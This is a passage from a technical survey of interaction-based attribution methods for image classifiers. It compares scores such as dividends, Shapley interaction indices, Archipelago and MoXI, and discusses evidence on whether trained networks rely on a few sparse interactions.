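Archipelago's score for a set I, v(I) − v(∅), is the sum of the dividends of all non-empty subsets of I, including I itself. For beak and wing, the score is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, which leaves out the trio's dividend.

Tsang and colleagues chose this score because they consider a pure interaction hard to interpret as a contribution. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" each lower the predicted sentiment, but the second word adds little once the first is there. Their interaction is therefore positive, although the two words together are negative and Archipelago gives the pair a negative score.

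Archipelago satisfies the Set Attribution axiom. Under this axiom, if a function is a sum of parts that use separate sets of features, each set's score is the value of its part. For x₁·x₂ + x₃, the pair gets x₁·x₂ and the third feature gets x₃. Summing the Integrated Gradients scores within each set also satisfies the axiom.

### Which scores add up to the output?

The table lists the scores for single patches and pairs in the hummingbird game.

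| Score | a and b, each | c | ab | ac and bc, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 (6 with the trio) |
| Shapley interaction index | 17/6 | 1/3 | 7/2 | 1/2 | 21/2 |
| Same index, corrected | 5/6 | −1/6 | 7/2 | 1/2 | 6 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | 10/3 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 5/6 | −1/6 | 7/2 | 1/2 | 6 |
| Archipelago | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

Archipelago's scores add up only for separate sets with no interactions between them. The sets {a, b} and {c} score 5 and 0, so their sum leaves out the trio's 1 point. To fix this, Archipelago merges overlapping interactions, which here gives one set of all three patches with a score of 6.

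Adding up to the output has a drawback when features are redundant. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, show that a feature's Shapley value is its effect alone plus a weighted sum of its joint effects with each other feature, so negative joint effects reduce it. Their example is

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

with on-off inputs. Feature 8 can supply 7 points alone but gets only 2½, because three others can supply 6. Feature 4 can supply just 4 points and gets 3¼. Chang and colleagues propose dropping the negative joint effects, which gives the two features 7 and 4. The scores of all eight features then total 32 for an output of 11, so they rank features by potential and don't divide the output.

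### A group and its members

The trio's dividend explains why merging beak and wing lowered their total Shapley value from 5⅔ to 5½. As separate patches, they receive two thirds of this dividend between them, but the merged patch receives half because it is one of two players sharing it.

Zheng and colleagues define a group's score without merging:

φ(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · d(T), summed over all T ⊇ S.

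For beak and wing, this is 3 + 2/3 = 11/3, which is 2 points less than the sum of their Shapley values. Zheng and colleagues prove that such a gap always comes from sets that contain some but not all of the group's members. Such a set adds to the members' Shapley values, but φ leaves it out because it doesn't depend on the whole group. In this game, the 2 missing points are the main effects of beak and wing. An interaction between the beak and the flower alone would have widened the gap.

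They use this to test whether a network treats a group as a unit. Their measure Q is the share of the members' total interaction strength, ignoring signs, that comes from sets containing the whole group. In networks trained on 20 known functions, Q averaged 0.95 for groups that always appeared whole and 0.01 for groups that never did. In a language model, Q was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which includes only half of the name "Blair Witch".

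The full definition of φ adds OR interactions to the dividends, which makes φ less well determined than a Shapley value. The hummingbird game has another exact description: 1 point if the beak or the wing is visible, 4 more if both are, and 1 more for all three patches. Its total size is 6, the same as for the dividends, so preferring small totals doesn't favor either one. Under this description, φ for beak and wing is 1 + 4 + 2/3 = 5⅔, and the gap disappears.

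Other scores avoid the conflict by dividing the dividends differently. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution over all coalitions with equal weight. It gives beak and wing 2¾ each, half of the 5½ they get when merged. The separate scores add up to the merged score for any pair, but not for larger groups. The flower gets ¼, so the three scores total 5¾ instead of the model's output of 6. The Owen value fixes the groups in advance and divides each dividend first among groups and then among their members. With beak and wing as a group, it gives them 2¾ each and the flower ½, which adds up to 6. *Dimensions of Power*, a 2026 guide to such scores, recommends the Owen value for seeing groups and their members at once, and a standard single-feature score for finding the individual signals a model is most sensitive to.

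### Choosing a score

The scores disagree about beak and wing because they answer different questions.

| Question about beak and wing | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do they add jointly when everything else is masked? | Dividend | 3 |
| What do they add jointly, on average, as other patches come and go? | Shapley interaction index | 3½ |
| What is their share if pairs must absorb all larger interactions? | Shapley–Taylor | 3⅓ |
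| What pair term belongs in the best simple approximation to the classifier? | Faith-Shap | 3½ |
| How far do they raise the logit by themselves, main effects included? | Archipelago | 5 |
| What is their share of the output if they count as one patch? | Shapley value after merging | 5½ |

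## How can interacting regions be found by masking parts of an image?

Computing every dividend for ten regions takes 1,024 model calls, one for each masked version of the image. Vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, typically divide their input into a 14×14 grid of patches. Those 196 patches have 2^196 coalitions, or about 10^59. Practical methods therefore evaluate a tiny share of the coalitions and rely on assumptions about the others.

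### Testing every pair in two contexts

Archipelago's detection step looks for pairs. For regions i and j, it uses four masked images to calculate the alternating sum Δ_ij(C), where C is the set of other regions left visible. A thorough test would average over every possible C, which brings back the exponential cost. Tsang and colleagues use only two contexts, one with all the other regions masked and one with all of them visible:

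score(i, j) = ½ [ Δ_ij(∅)² + Δ_ij(all others)² ].

In the hummingbird game, the beak and wing have joint effects of 3 and 4 in these contexts, so they score (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. The beak and flower score (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Squaring keeps effects of opposite sign from cancelling, so each pair in the majority vote scores 1, compared with 0 under the Shapley interaction index. But squaring hides the sign, so the score doesn't show whether two features complement each other or are redundant.

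Each context reveals some interactions that the other does not. If a classifier responds to a cat's ear, nose and fur only when all three are visible, the ear and nose have no joint effect while the fur is masked. If any one of three spotty regions is enough for the classifier to predict "dog", two of them have no joint effect while the third is visible.

The pairs share most of their masked images. For n regions, the detector needs every image with at most two regions visible and every image with at most two masked. This takes n² + n + 2 calls, or 112 for ten regions and 422 for twenty.

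To form larger sets, the method takes the highest-scoring pairs (five, in the image examples) and merges any that share a region. Tsang and colleagues reason that an interaction among several features implies an interaction between every two of them. But pairs that share a feature don't always form a larger interaction. For example, the function x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ has two interacting pairs and no three-way interaction, but merging the pairs produces a set of three. Because the number of pairs is fixed, the method also returns five pairs for a classifier with hardly any interactions.

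Both contexts can also miss the same interaction. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when at least three of five patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. With the other three patches masked, a pair isn't enough to change the output, and with the other three visible, the pair isn't needed. Every pair scores 0, although the patches interact. Tsang and colleagues consider interactions that need a particular mixture of visible and masked features unlikely. That assumption looks risky, because many photographs seem to contain several sets of patches that are each sufficient for the classification.

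In 2020, Tsang and colleagues tested the detector on four artificial functions of 40 features, three of which contained AND rules over as many as 20 features. They measured how well each method ranked the true pairs above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the three functions with AND rules, the detector scored 1.0 and four other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.56. The detector's two contexts always reveal the interaction between a pair of features in a 20-feature rule, but random contexts almost never do. If coin flips decide which features are visible, only one context in 262,144 shows the rule's other 18 features. However, Tsang and colleagues designed the functions to suit the detector's contexts, so the perfect scores don't show that real classifiers contain such rules.

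The paper's image test used ResNet152, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet photographs divided into superpixels, with a black baseline. Adding the second context changed the list of top pairs a lot, while adding a third, random context changed it little. The paper takes this as support for using only two contexts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each extra context has less weight in the average, so the list would tend to change less anyway. The paper also reports a score of 0.919 for agreement with human-labelled image segments, against 0.786 for Integrated Gradients, but this tests Archipelago's set score, not its detector.

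### Adding one patch at a time

In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) look directly for a small group of patches that produces a high output, without first listing pairs. Finding the best group of each size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large images. Their method, MoXI, instead uses a greedy search. It starts with everything masked, tries each patch alone and keeps the one with the highest output. It then tries each remaining patch together with those already kept, adds the best one, and repeats.

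Interactions enter through a line of algebra. If S is the group so far and b is a candidate patch, the gain from adding b is

v(S ∪ b) − v(S) = [ v(b) − v(∅) ] + [ v(S ∪ b) − v(S) − v(b) + v(∅) ].

Sumiyasu and colleagues call the first bracket the self-context Shapley value, because it is the Shapley value of b in a game with no other players. The second is the self-context interaction, which equals the dividend of the pair when the whole group S counts as a single feature. A patch that repeats information already in the group interacts negatively with the group, which lowers the patch's rank. MoXI doesn't need to calculate the two parts separately because comparing v(S ∪ b) across patches is enough, and Sumiyasu and colleagues concede that the algorithm "seems trivial in hindsight".

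In the hummingbird game, the beak and wing tie for first place with an output of 1 each. If MoXI picks the beak, the wing comes next and the flower last. The wing adds 4, of which 1 is its own effect and 3 is its interaction with the beak.

MoXI can also start from the full image and remove the patch whose absence lowers the output most. The drop from removing two patches is the sum of their separate drops minus their joint effect in the full image. In the redundant model h, removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0 + 0 − (−4) = 4.

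A complete run takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 calls, or 19,306 for 196 patches. Sumiyasu and colleagues contrast this quadratic growth with the exponential growth in calls for exact Shapley values. MoXI needs fewer calls because it solves an easier problem, not because it computes the same Shapley values more efficiently.

For heat maps, MoXI stops adding patches once the predicted label is correct, or stops removing them once it is wrong. In a timing test on 100 images, it needed a median of 6 additions or 10 removals, which take about 1,160 and 1,900 calls to the classifier. Adding took 0.60 seconds on average and removing took 1.34, compared with 17.9 seconds for Shapley values estimated by sampling. However, the Shapley calculation scores every patch, while MoXI ranks only the few it picks.

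The main experiment used ViT-T, a small vision transformer, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly when nothing was masked. The table shows ViT-T's accuracy when different methods chose the patches. Attention rollout and Grad-CAM estimate importance from a network's internal attention weights and feature maps.

| Method that ranked the patches | Accuracy with 4% of the image visible | Accuracy with 10% of the image hidden |
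|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% | 16% |
| Shapley value | 25% | not stated |
| Attention rollout | 4% | about 79% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | about 79% |

Four percent of the image is about eight patches. MoXI has an advantage in this test because it chooses patches by checking the classifier's output on the same kind of masked image. A fairer comparison is with a reduced version of MoXI that scores each patch alone and ignores interactions. The reduced version did worse than the full method because, according to Sumiyasu and colleagues, it often picks patches with similar information.

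Another test of MoXI used images with known redundancy. Each image contained four handwritten digits, and the correct label was the sum of the different digits, so a second 7 added nothing. In all 10,000 test images, the largest digit appeared twice. When only two or three digits were visible, a ResNet-18 was more accurate if they had been selected using MoXI rather than Shapley values or solo scores. This is good evidence that the greedy search avoids duplicates.

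The paper also concludes from its heat maps that the classifier requires both object and background, which is less convincing. For a photograph of a duck, the patches MoXI added included some of the sea. Adding patches can show that a group is sufficient, but not that each part of it is necessary. The removal search is a better test of necessity, and it highlighted only the duck.

### When no single patch helps

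A one-at-a-time search can overlook a group whose members do nothing alone. Suppose an image has four patches and the logit is

v = 10ab + 2c + d.

Patches a and b together add 10 points to the output, but neither adds anything alone. A search that adds one patch at a time picks c first, for an output of 2, and then d, for an output of 3. Adding a or b next leaves the output at 3, and adding the other raises it to 13, so the most important pair comes last. A search that adds two patches at a time compares all six pairs and picks a and b first.

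Removing patches also works here, since hiding a lowers the output from 13 to 3. But it fails if another pair can produce the same output. Let v = 10 if a and b are both visible, or if c and d are, and 0 otherwise. Adding any single patch to the masked image, or removing any single patch from the full one, leaves the output unchanged. Adding patches two at a time still finds a pair that is sufficient to produce the output of 10. Archipelago's detector gives all six pairs the same score of 50 and merges the four patches into one set, which doesn't show that there are two alternative pairs.

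*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) extends MoXI's search to r patches per step. Its method, VX-CODE, explains object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. For each masked image, the value function compares every box the detector proposes with the original detection. It multiplies the overlap between the two boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities and returns the highest product.

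Larger steps cost more:

| Search | Calls for n regions | 10 regions | 196 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | 2^n | 1,024 | about 10^59 |
| Archipelago's detector | n² + n + 2 | 112 | 38,614 |
| One patch at a time | n(n + 1)/2 | 55 | 19,306 |
| Two patches at a time | about n³/12 | 95 | 632,247 |

VX-CODE uses two shortcuts. It tests combinations of only the 30 patches that do best when added on their own, and after choosing 10% of the patches it goes back to adding one at a time. With 196 patches, this would reduce the last figure in the table to about 21,800. In a test on 50 detections, the shortcuts cut the average time from 768 to 96 seconds with almost no change in the results. But ranking patches individually can discard the pairs that the larger steps are meant to find. In the example above, a shortlist of two patches would contain c and d.

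Yamauchi and colleagues tested VX-CODE on 1,000 detections for each combination of two detectors and two datasets. They added patches in ranked order and measured the area under the curve of similarity to the original detection, where higher is better. For the detector DETR on the MS-COCO dataset, VX-CODE scored 0.904 with one patch per step and 0.909 with three. The best earlier method, SSGrad-CAM++, scored 0.871.

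For another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the PASCAL VOC dataset, VX-CODE scored only 0.827 with one patch per step, while SSGrad-CAM++ scored 0.890. This is surprising because VX-CODE chooses each patch to maximise the same similarity that the test measures. Poor early choices probably lowered its score. Two patches per step raised the score to 0.841 and three to 0.850, still below SSGrad-CAM++. Larger steps don't always help, since for DETR on the same dataset the score fell from 0.841 to 0.838. Yamauchi and colleagues explain that when very little of the image is visible, many patches give nearly the same output, so the search has little basis for choosing between them. In one photograph of a mug, the one-patch search missed the rim and handle, while larger steps found them early.

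They also trained a detector on a set of images, 70% of which had a square marker added just outside the object's bounding box as a clue. For an aeroplane, VX-CODE highlighted both the plane and the marker, while two other methods highlighted only the marker.

The paper's general definition of an interaction is not the same as a dividend. It takes a group's gain over the baseline and subtracts the gains of all smaller groups inside it. For two patches this equals the dividend, but for the additive function a + b + c, where each patch contributes 1, it gives 3 − 6 − 3 = −6, while the dividend is 0. The gains of the pairs already include those of the single patches, so the formula subtracts the single-patch gains more than once. This doesn't affect which patches the search picks, because the search compares only the outputs.

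### Splitting an image into regions

A grid of patches cuts across objects. Two papers from 2026 instead build regions from the image itself and arrange them in a hierarchy, so their methods can examine large regions first and split only those that matter.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of colour range squared × area × √perimeter. The result is a tree with the whole image at the top. They then work downwards, using Owen values to divide the credit. If the first split produces regions A and B, the score of A is its average effect with B masked and with B visible:

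½ [ v(A) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(A ∪ B) − v(B) ].

Splitting A further repeats this calculation inside A, once with B masked and once with B visible. Each of these splits takes two calls, and splitting every region down to depth d takes (2/3)(4^d − 1) calls. For 32 regions, that is 682 calls instead of the 4.3 billion needed to evaluate every coalition. In practice, ShapBPT has a budget of 100 to 1,000 calls and keeps splitting the region with the highest score.

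Each split also reveals an interaction, because the difference between A's two effects is the alternating sum for A and B. ShapBPT averages the effects and outputs one score per pixel, so this difference is lost, though reporting it would require no extra calls. The tree also limits which interactions the method could find. If the tree groups patches a and b on one side and c and d on the other, no masked image shows only a and c, so their dividend remains unknown.

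Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with several other methods in seven experiments, on models including ResNet50, two vision transformers and an object detector. On average, it did better than splitting the image into rectangles with the same number of model calls. In a separate study, 20 people ranked four kinds of map by how well each explained a prediction. They placed ShapBPT first 51% of the time, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM.

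We can learn little about interactions from these results. ShapBPT's regions follow colour boundaries, so its maps tend to trace the outlines of objects whatever the classifier does inside them. When Rashid and colleagues left colour out of the merging rule, the best overlap between the maps and the labelled objects fell by 24%. In one of the seven experiments, they replaced the classifier with a purely additive function, which has no interactions.

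In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) use the classifier to build the hierarchy. They start with regions enclosed by detected edges and merge neighbours that produce similar outputs when each is shown alone. They calculate that arranging 50 features in levels of 2, 5 and 5 reduces the number of evaluations from 2^50 to 4,096.

They argue that ordinary Shapley values can give zero to every pixel in a region that matters only as a whole. That is impossible if the region changes the output when it appears, because adding its pixels one at a time must change the output at some point. It is safer to argue that each pixel's share may be very small.

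Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof that if a region is enough for a label, so is every larger region containing it in the hierarchy. The proof assumes that a merged region's output is the average of its parts' outputs, which interactions violate. For example, the beak and wing each give 1, but together they give 5 instead of the average, 1. When regions conflict, the merged output can fall below the average, as in the photograph where extra pixels changed the label from "ladybug" to "newt".

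On ImageNet photographs with labelled objects, O-Shap's maps had an average overlap of 0.34 with the objects, against 0.28 for standard SHAP, a widely used Shapley-based method. SHAP did better on a test using bounding boxes, scoring 0.61 to O-Shap's 0.47. Maps score well on both tests by finding the object, even if the classifier relied partly on the background.

### Sampling coalitions at random

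Another approach is to choose contexts at random. One can estimate the Shapley interaction index of a pair by treating the pair as one feature, shuffling all the features, and letting C be the features that come before the pair. Four model calls give Δ_ij(C), and its average over many shuffles approaches the index. Chang and colleagues also use random orders to estimate their score that drops negative interactions.

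This procedure makes no assumption about the order of the interactions, but its estimates are noisy, and halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Drawing separate samples for each pair is also wasteful. With 100 shuffles for each of the 19,110 pairs in a 14×14 grid, the procedure would take 7.6 million calls to the classifier.

Regression uses every masked image to estimate all the pairs at once. It fits a formula with a constant, a term for each feature and a term for each pair. The 2024 test of KernelSHAP-IQ used 14 superpixels, which gives 106 terms and 16,384 coalitions, few enough to evaluate in full. With 196 patches, the formula has 19,307 terms, and the fit generally needs at least that many model calls. The formula has no terms for larger interactions, so the fit assigns their effects to pairs and single features. The open-source Python library shapiq offers estimators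 of both kinds.

### Searching for a short list of dividends

If nearly all the dividends are zero, an algorithm can find the nonzero ones without testing every coalition. This resembles group testing, in which a laboratory pools many blood samples and tests individuals only if the pool is positive.

If only one set of patches has a non-zero dividend, binary search can find its members. When the 196 patches are revealed in any fixed order, the output changes when the last member of the set appears. Binary search finds that patch in at most eight model calls. The next member is found by keeping that patch visible and repeating the search among the patches before it. This works even if no member affects the output alone, which is the case where the greedy search failed. With several interacting sets, an algorithm also has to separate their effects.

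*Learning to Understand* (2024) presents an algorithm that, under certain assumptions, recovers K non-zero dividends among n features using a number of model calls proportional to K·n. If no interaction involves more than t features, another version tolerates noise and uses a number of calls proportional to K·t·log n. In several examples, the resulting explanations were up to twice as faithful as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms.

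In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) use the results from earlier masked inputs to choose each new one. Finding s non-zero dividends of order d or less among n patches takes a number of calls proportional to s·d·log(n/d), which they show is close to the minimum. For 100 dividends of order up to five among 196 patches, the formula gives about 2,600 calls times an unknown constant. A second version needs up to d times as many calls but can make more of them in parallel. They demonstrated the method by reconstructing hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points, so its performance on image classifiers remains an open question.

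Redundancy is a problem for these algorithms, because a single OR interaction among ten regions becomes 1,023 non-zero dividends.

### Coarse regions and unnatural images

All these methods treat each region as one feature, so they miss any interaction within it. Smaller regions reduce this problem but require many more model calls. Halving the width and height of every patch gives four times as many patches, so testing all the pairs takes about 16 times as many calls.

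The searches also depend on how the classifier responds to images with most patches hidden. MoXI makes its first choices when only one or two patches are visible. Sumiyasu and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes predicts the correct label early, with very low confidence, and then changes its prediction as more patches are added. Their software lets users set a minimum confidence that the classifier must reach before the search stops.

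For vision transformers, MoXI doesn't need a baseline colour because it leaves the masked patches out of the input. But a picture made of eight patches is still unlike a normal photograph.

Sumiyasu and colleagues checked whether their removal rankings depended on masking by adding heavy noise or fog to the chosen patches instead. Accuracy still fell faster with MoXI's rankings than with those of the other methods, which suggests that MoXI had found patches that matter in more ordinary images. That test started with most of the photograph intact, and there is no similar check for the result with only 4% of the image visible.

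## Do trained image classifiers rely on a few strong interactions?

Algorithms that search for a short list of dividends work only if most dividends are close to zero. Much of the evidence on whether they are comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also wrote several of the dividend papers discussed above. The group treats the strongest dividends as the patterns a network uses to classify an image.

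### Measuring every dividend

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, divided images into eight to ten parts, few enough to evaluate every coalition. They marked nine parts by hand in each of 50 face photographs, such as the forehead, left eye and chin, and eight in each of 20 bird photographs, such as the head, wing and tail. They also used 100 handwritten 3s. The networks were LeNet, AlexNet and several VGGs and ResNets, all convolutional. Each predicted whether a digit was a 3, whether a face wore glasses, or whether a picture showed a bird or only background.

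Nine parts form 512 coalitions. For each coalition, Li and Zhang replaced the parts outside it with average pixel values (black for the digits), ran the network and recorded the log-odds of the correct class. The 512 outputs give 512 dividends. The marked parts didn't cover the background, so Li and Zhang averaged each dividend over backgrounds that ranged from fully masked to fully visible.

They call a dividend salient if its absolute value is more than 5% of the largest one for the same input. Across their image, tabular and 3D data, an input had about 20 to 80 salient dividends. For an input divided into nine parts, that would be 4% to 16% of the 512 possible sets. This is a finding about trained networks, because a random function would have many more salient dividends. If the outputs for all subsets of ten regions were pure noise, well over half of the 1,024 dividends would exceed the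 threshold.

Hundreds of dividends just below 5% could still add up to a lot, so we also need to know how well the strong ones alone reproduce the network's outputs. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing dividends one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least worsened the match to the network's outputs on masked inputs. For most networks, 10 to 100 dividends were enough for a good approximation, which is 1% to 10% of all sets when there are ten features. However, their summary measure includes only the error on the unmasked input, where the omitted positive and negative dividends can cancel.

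### Why there might be few

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved an upper limit on the number of salient dividends. Write ū(m) for the average output, measured relative to the baseline output, over all coalitions of m regions. The theorem has three conditions:

- Limited order: no interaction involves more than M of the n regions, where M is less than n.
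- Rising output: ū(m) never falls as m grows. Adding regions to a particular image may lower the output, as it did for the ladybug, provided that the average doesn't fall.
- Gradual loss: if m′ is smaller than m, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m), for some positive number p. With p = 1.2, images with half their regions visible must keep at least 44% of the full image's output on average.

The proof works with A(k), the sum of all dividends of order k. A set of k regions lies inside a random coalition of m regions with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

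ū(m) = Σ [ C(m, k) / C(n, k) ] · A(k), summed over k from 1 to M.

The conditions on the average output keep ū(m) between ū(1) and m^p · ū(1). Ren, Gao and colleagues show that A(k) then grows roughly like n^p at most. To turn this total into a count, let τ be the smallest absolute value that counts as salient, and let η be the fraction of the dividends' total absolute size that remains after positive and negative values cancel. Order k then has at most |A(k)| / (τ|η|) salient dividends. The number of possible sets grows like n^k, so when k is greater than p, the share of sets with salient dividends shrinks as n grows. The limit is not very informative if the positive and negative dividends nearly cancel, because η is then close to zero.

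The conditions were checked on three language models, using ten words from each sentence, so the results are only indirect evidence about image classifiers. The average output rose steadily in about 85% to 90% of sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The models averaged 29 to 51 salient dividends per sentence out of 1,024, while the calculated limits averaged 184 to 293. Sentences that broke the rising-output condition had more salient dividends, averaging 43 to 80. The limited-order condition hardly mattered here, because setting M to 9 excluded only one of the 1,024 sets.

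Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases where dividends are not sparse, such as a network with random noise in its output or a task that depends on whether a count is odd or even. The case most relevant to photographs is a large OR rule, such as one in which any of many blue patches is enough to indicate sky. They suggest treating such a rule as one pattern and removing it before counting the rest. Many photographs contain several sets of patches that are each sufficient for the label, so this exception may be common in image classification.

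### Do the same interactions recur?

Each image could have only a few strong interactions, but these could differ from image to image. To check, Li and Zhang collected the sets that were most often salient within a category, raising the threshold for salience to 10% of the largest dividend. A list of 30 to 100 sets typically covered 60% to 80% of an input's salient dividends. For an input with nine parts, 100 sets chosen at random would cover about 20%. A salient set also tended to push the output in the same direction each time. The average agreement was above 80%, and the minimum possible is 50%.

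They then compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient sets were also salient in the other, and the overlap was higher for stronger dividends. For randomly chosen sets, the overlap was usually below 5%. That baseline is easy to beat, since single parts and small groups may be important in any network. Random sets of the same orders would have been a fairer baseline.

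A stricter measure compares the sizes of all the dividends and equals 1 if they are identical. Ren and colleagues applied it in 2021 to pairs of five-layer networks that had the same design and tabular training data but different initial weights. The similarity was only 0.25 to 0.40, and rose to 0.45 to 0.63 with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network. The strongest interactions therefore seem fairly stable, while many others depend on the random initial weights.

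*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) extracts interactions that several networks share. It reports that these are sparser and generalize better than ordinary dividends, which is unsurprising because the method selects them for being shared.

Recurrence also depends on the training data. When Li and Zhang added wrong labels or noise to a tabular dataset, fewer interactions recurred. In an image experiment, they coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. Networks trained on these pictures relied much less on interactions between regions, because colour alone was enough.

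### Pairs in small, medium and large contexts

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, studied how the joint effect of two patches depends on how many other patches are visible. For each pair, they averaged the alternating sum Δ_ij(C) over contexts C with exactly m other patches. They call m the order of the interaction, but here order means the size of the context, not the number of features in an interacting set. For the beak and wing of the hummingbird, the average is 3 when m = 0 and 4 when m = 1.

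In AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, the averages were usually large when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the other patches were visible, and small when about half were. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same U-shaped curve in five vision transformers and in networks for text and 3D shapes.

They attribute it to the number of possible contexts. With n patches there are C(n − 2, m) contexts of size m, and this number is greatest when m is about half of n. They assume that the training signals from different contexts average out to zero, and prove that the strength of learning is then proportional to

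(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m).

Middle-sized contexts pull the network's weights in many different directions, so their effects on training mostly cancel.

But the measurement involves the same kind of cancellation, since it averages over contexts before taking absolute values. Suppose the outputs for ten patches were random numbers. There is one context each of sizes 0 and 8 but 70 of size 4, so the typical average at size 4 would be 1/√70, or 12%, of its value at size 0 or 8. A random function would therefore produce a U-shaped curve without any training, so the shape alone is weak evidence that networks have trouble learning from middle-sized contexts. The curve also appears early in training and hardly changes, which fits this explanation. To match the theoretical curve to the data, Deng and colleagues had to replace n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks learn redundant features.

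### What changes during training

Later studies use "order" in its usual sense, the number of features in the interacting set. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, trained AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16 on three image datasets and measured AND and OR interactions among ten randomly chosen patches. The random initial weights produced mostly middle-order interactions. Early training removed these and left mainly low-order ones. Once the network began to overfit, meaning its test loss rose above its training loss, the new interactions were again mostly middle-order.

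This is compatible with the U-shaped curve because the two studies measure different things. Cheng and colleagues add up the strength of all sets of each order, and ten patches have 252 sets of order five but only ten of order one. If the outputs were pure noise, the total for AND interactions would peak at order six. The results therefore support their view that overfitting adds interactions resembling noise, but don't show that networks are biased toward groups of about five patches.

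He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether individual interactions generalize by training a second network on the test images. They count an interaction as generalizable if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign. They describe three phases of training. In the first, the network loses interactions that don't generalize and gains a few simple ones that do. In the second, it gains more complex interactions, which generalize less well. In the third, it gains mostly complex interactions that rarely generalize, and the gap between training and test loss widens.

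The non-generalizable interactions and the gap increase together, but this doesn't establish He and colleagues' claim that the interactions directly cause the gap. An interaction may also be missing from the second network because that network started from different random weights, not because the interaction fails on test images.

In a 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues changed which interactions a network learns by adding a training penalty that discouraged either large-context or small-context effects. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the gap between training and test loss was 0.58 after normal training, 0.38 when they discouraged large contexts and 0.76 when they discouraged small ones. The network discouraged from using large contexts also fitted the training images less well, with a training loss of 0.093 compared with 0.004 for the other two. Its penalty used the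 output for the complete image, so it may have reduced overconfidence directly as well as changing the interactions.

*Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) reports a similar bias towards simplicity in networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. That makes sense, since high-order dividends magnify small random changes.

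### A network built from dividends

*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network whose internal units correspond to dividends, which makes the dividends easy to read off. Each unit combines several units from the layer below and is active only if all of them are. Each unit's output therefore depends only on a particular set of input features and is zero if any of them is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so the dividend d(T) is the total contribution of the units whose set is T.

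A HarsanyiNet for the hummingbird game could have four units, for the beak, the wing, the pair and the trio, with contributions of 1, 1, 3 and 1. Running it once on the full image gives all four dividends without running the masked images. Dividing each dividend equally among its features gives the exact Shapley values, including 17/6 for the beak.

A HarsanyiNet can't have more non-zero dividends than units, apart from the baseline term, so its sparsity comes from the design and isn't evidence about ordinary classifiers. It also can't explain an existing ResNet, so anyone who wants these exact scores has to train a HarsanyiNet and use it in place of the original model.

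### Would the results hold for pixels?

Hand-marked parts could make a classifier look simpler than it is. To address this, Li and Zhang repeated their face experiment with superpixels on two ResNets. The dividends were still sparse, and some of the strong sets covered two eyes or half a face. The random patches used by Cheng and colleagues also partly address this concern, as do the nine random patches Chen and colleagues used for image generators, where the interactions were also sparse. But all these tests used few regions.

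The number of strong dividends also depends on the baseline values used for masking. In 2021, Ren and colleagues tuned the baseline for a tabular dataset, allowing each value to move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and this reduced the number of strong dividends. Li and Zhang's image results don't depend on such tuning, because they masked with average or black pixels.

It is much harder to know whether sparsity extends to thousands of pixels, since nobody can evaluate all the coalitions. The group's papers describe the number of salient interactions as growing like n^p. Cheng and colleagues put p between 1.5 and 2, while He and colleagues put it between 0.9 and 1.2. Across both ranges, n^p is between about 8 and 100 for ten regions, and between about 115 and 38,000 for the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Even 38,000 would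 be a tiny share of the 10^59 possible sets, but far too many for a person to read. Dividing an "eye" region into pixels may also add interactions that were hidden inside it.

Work from outside the group provides limited evidence on sparsity. The image–text study by Dong and colleagues had only two players, too few to test it. The results of *Learning to Understand* offer some indirect support, since its search algorithm relies on most dividends being zero.

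### Are interactions concepts?

Li and Zhang call salient interactions "concepts", but acknowledge that dividends might be only a "mathematical game", because they reproduce the outputs of any function. They answer that strong dividends are few, recur across images and networks, and usually push the output in a consistent direction. This is reasonable evidence that dividends capture something stable in the network, but weaker evidence that they match human ideas, since any combination of parts called "nose" and "left eye" will sound meaningful.

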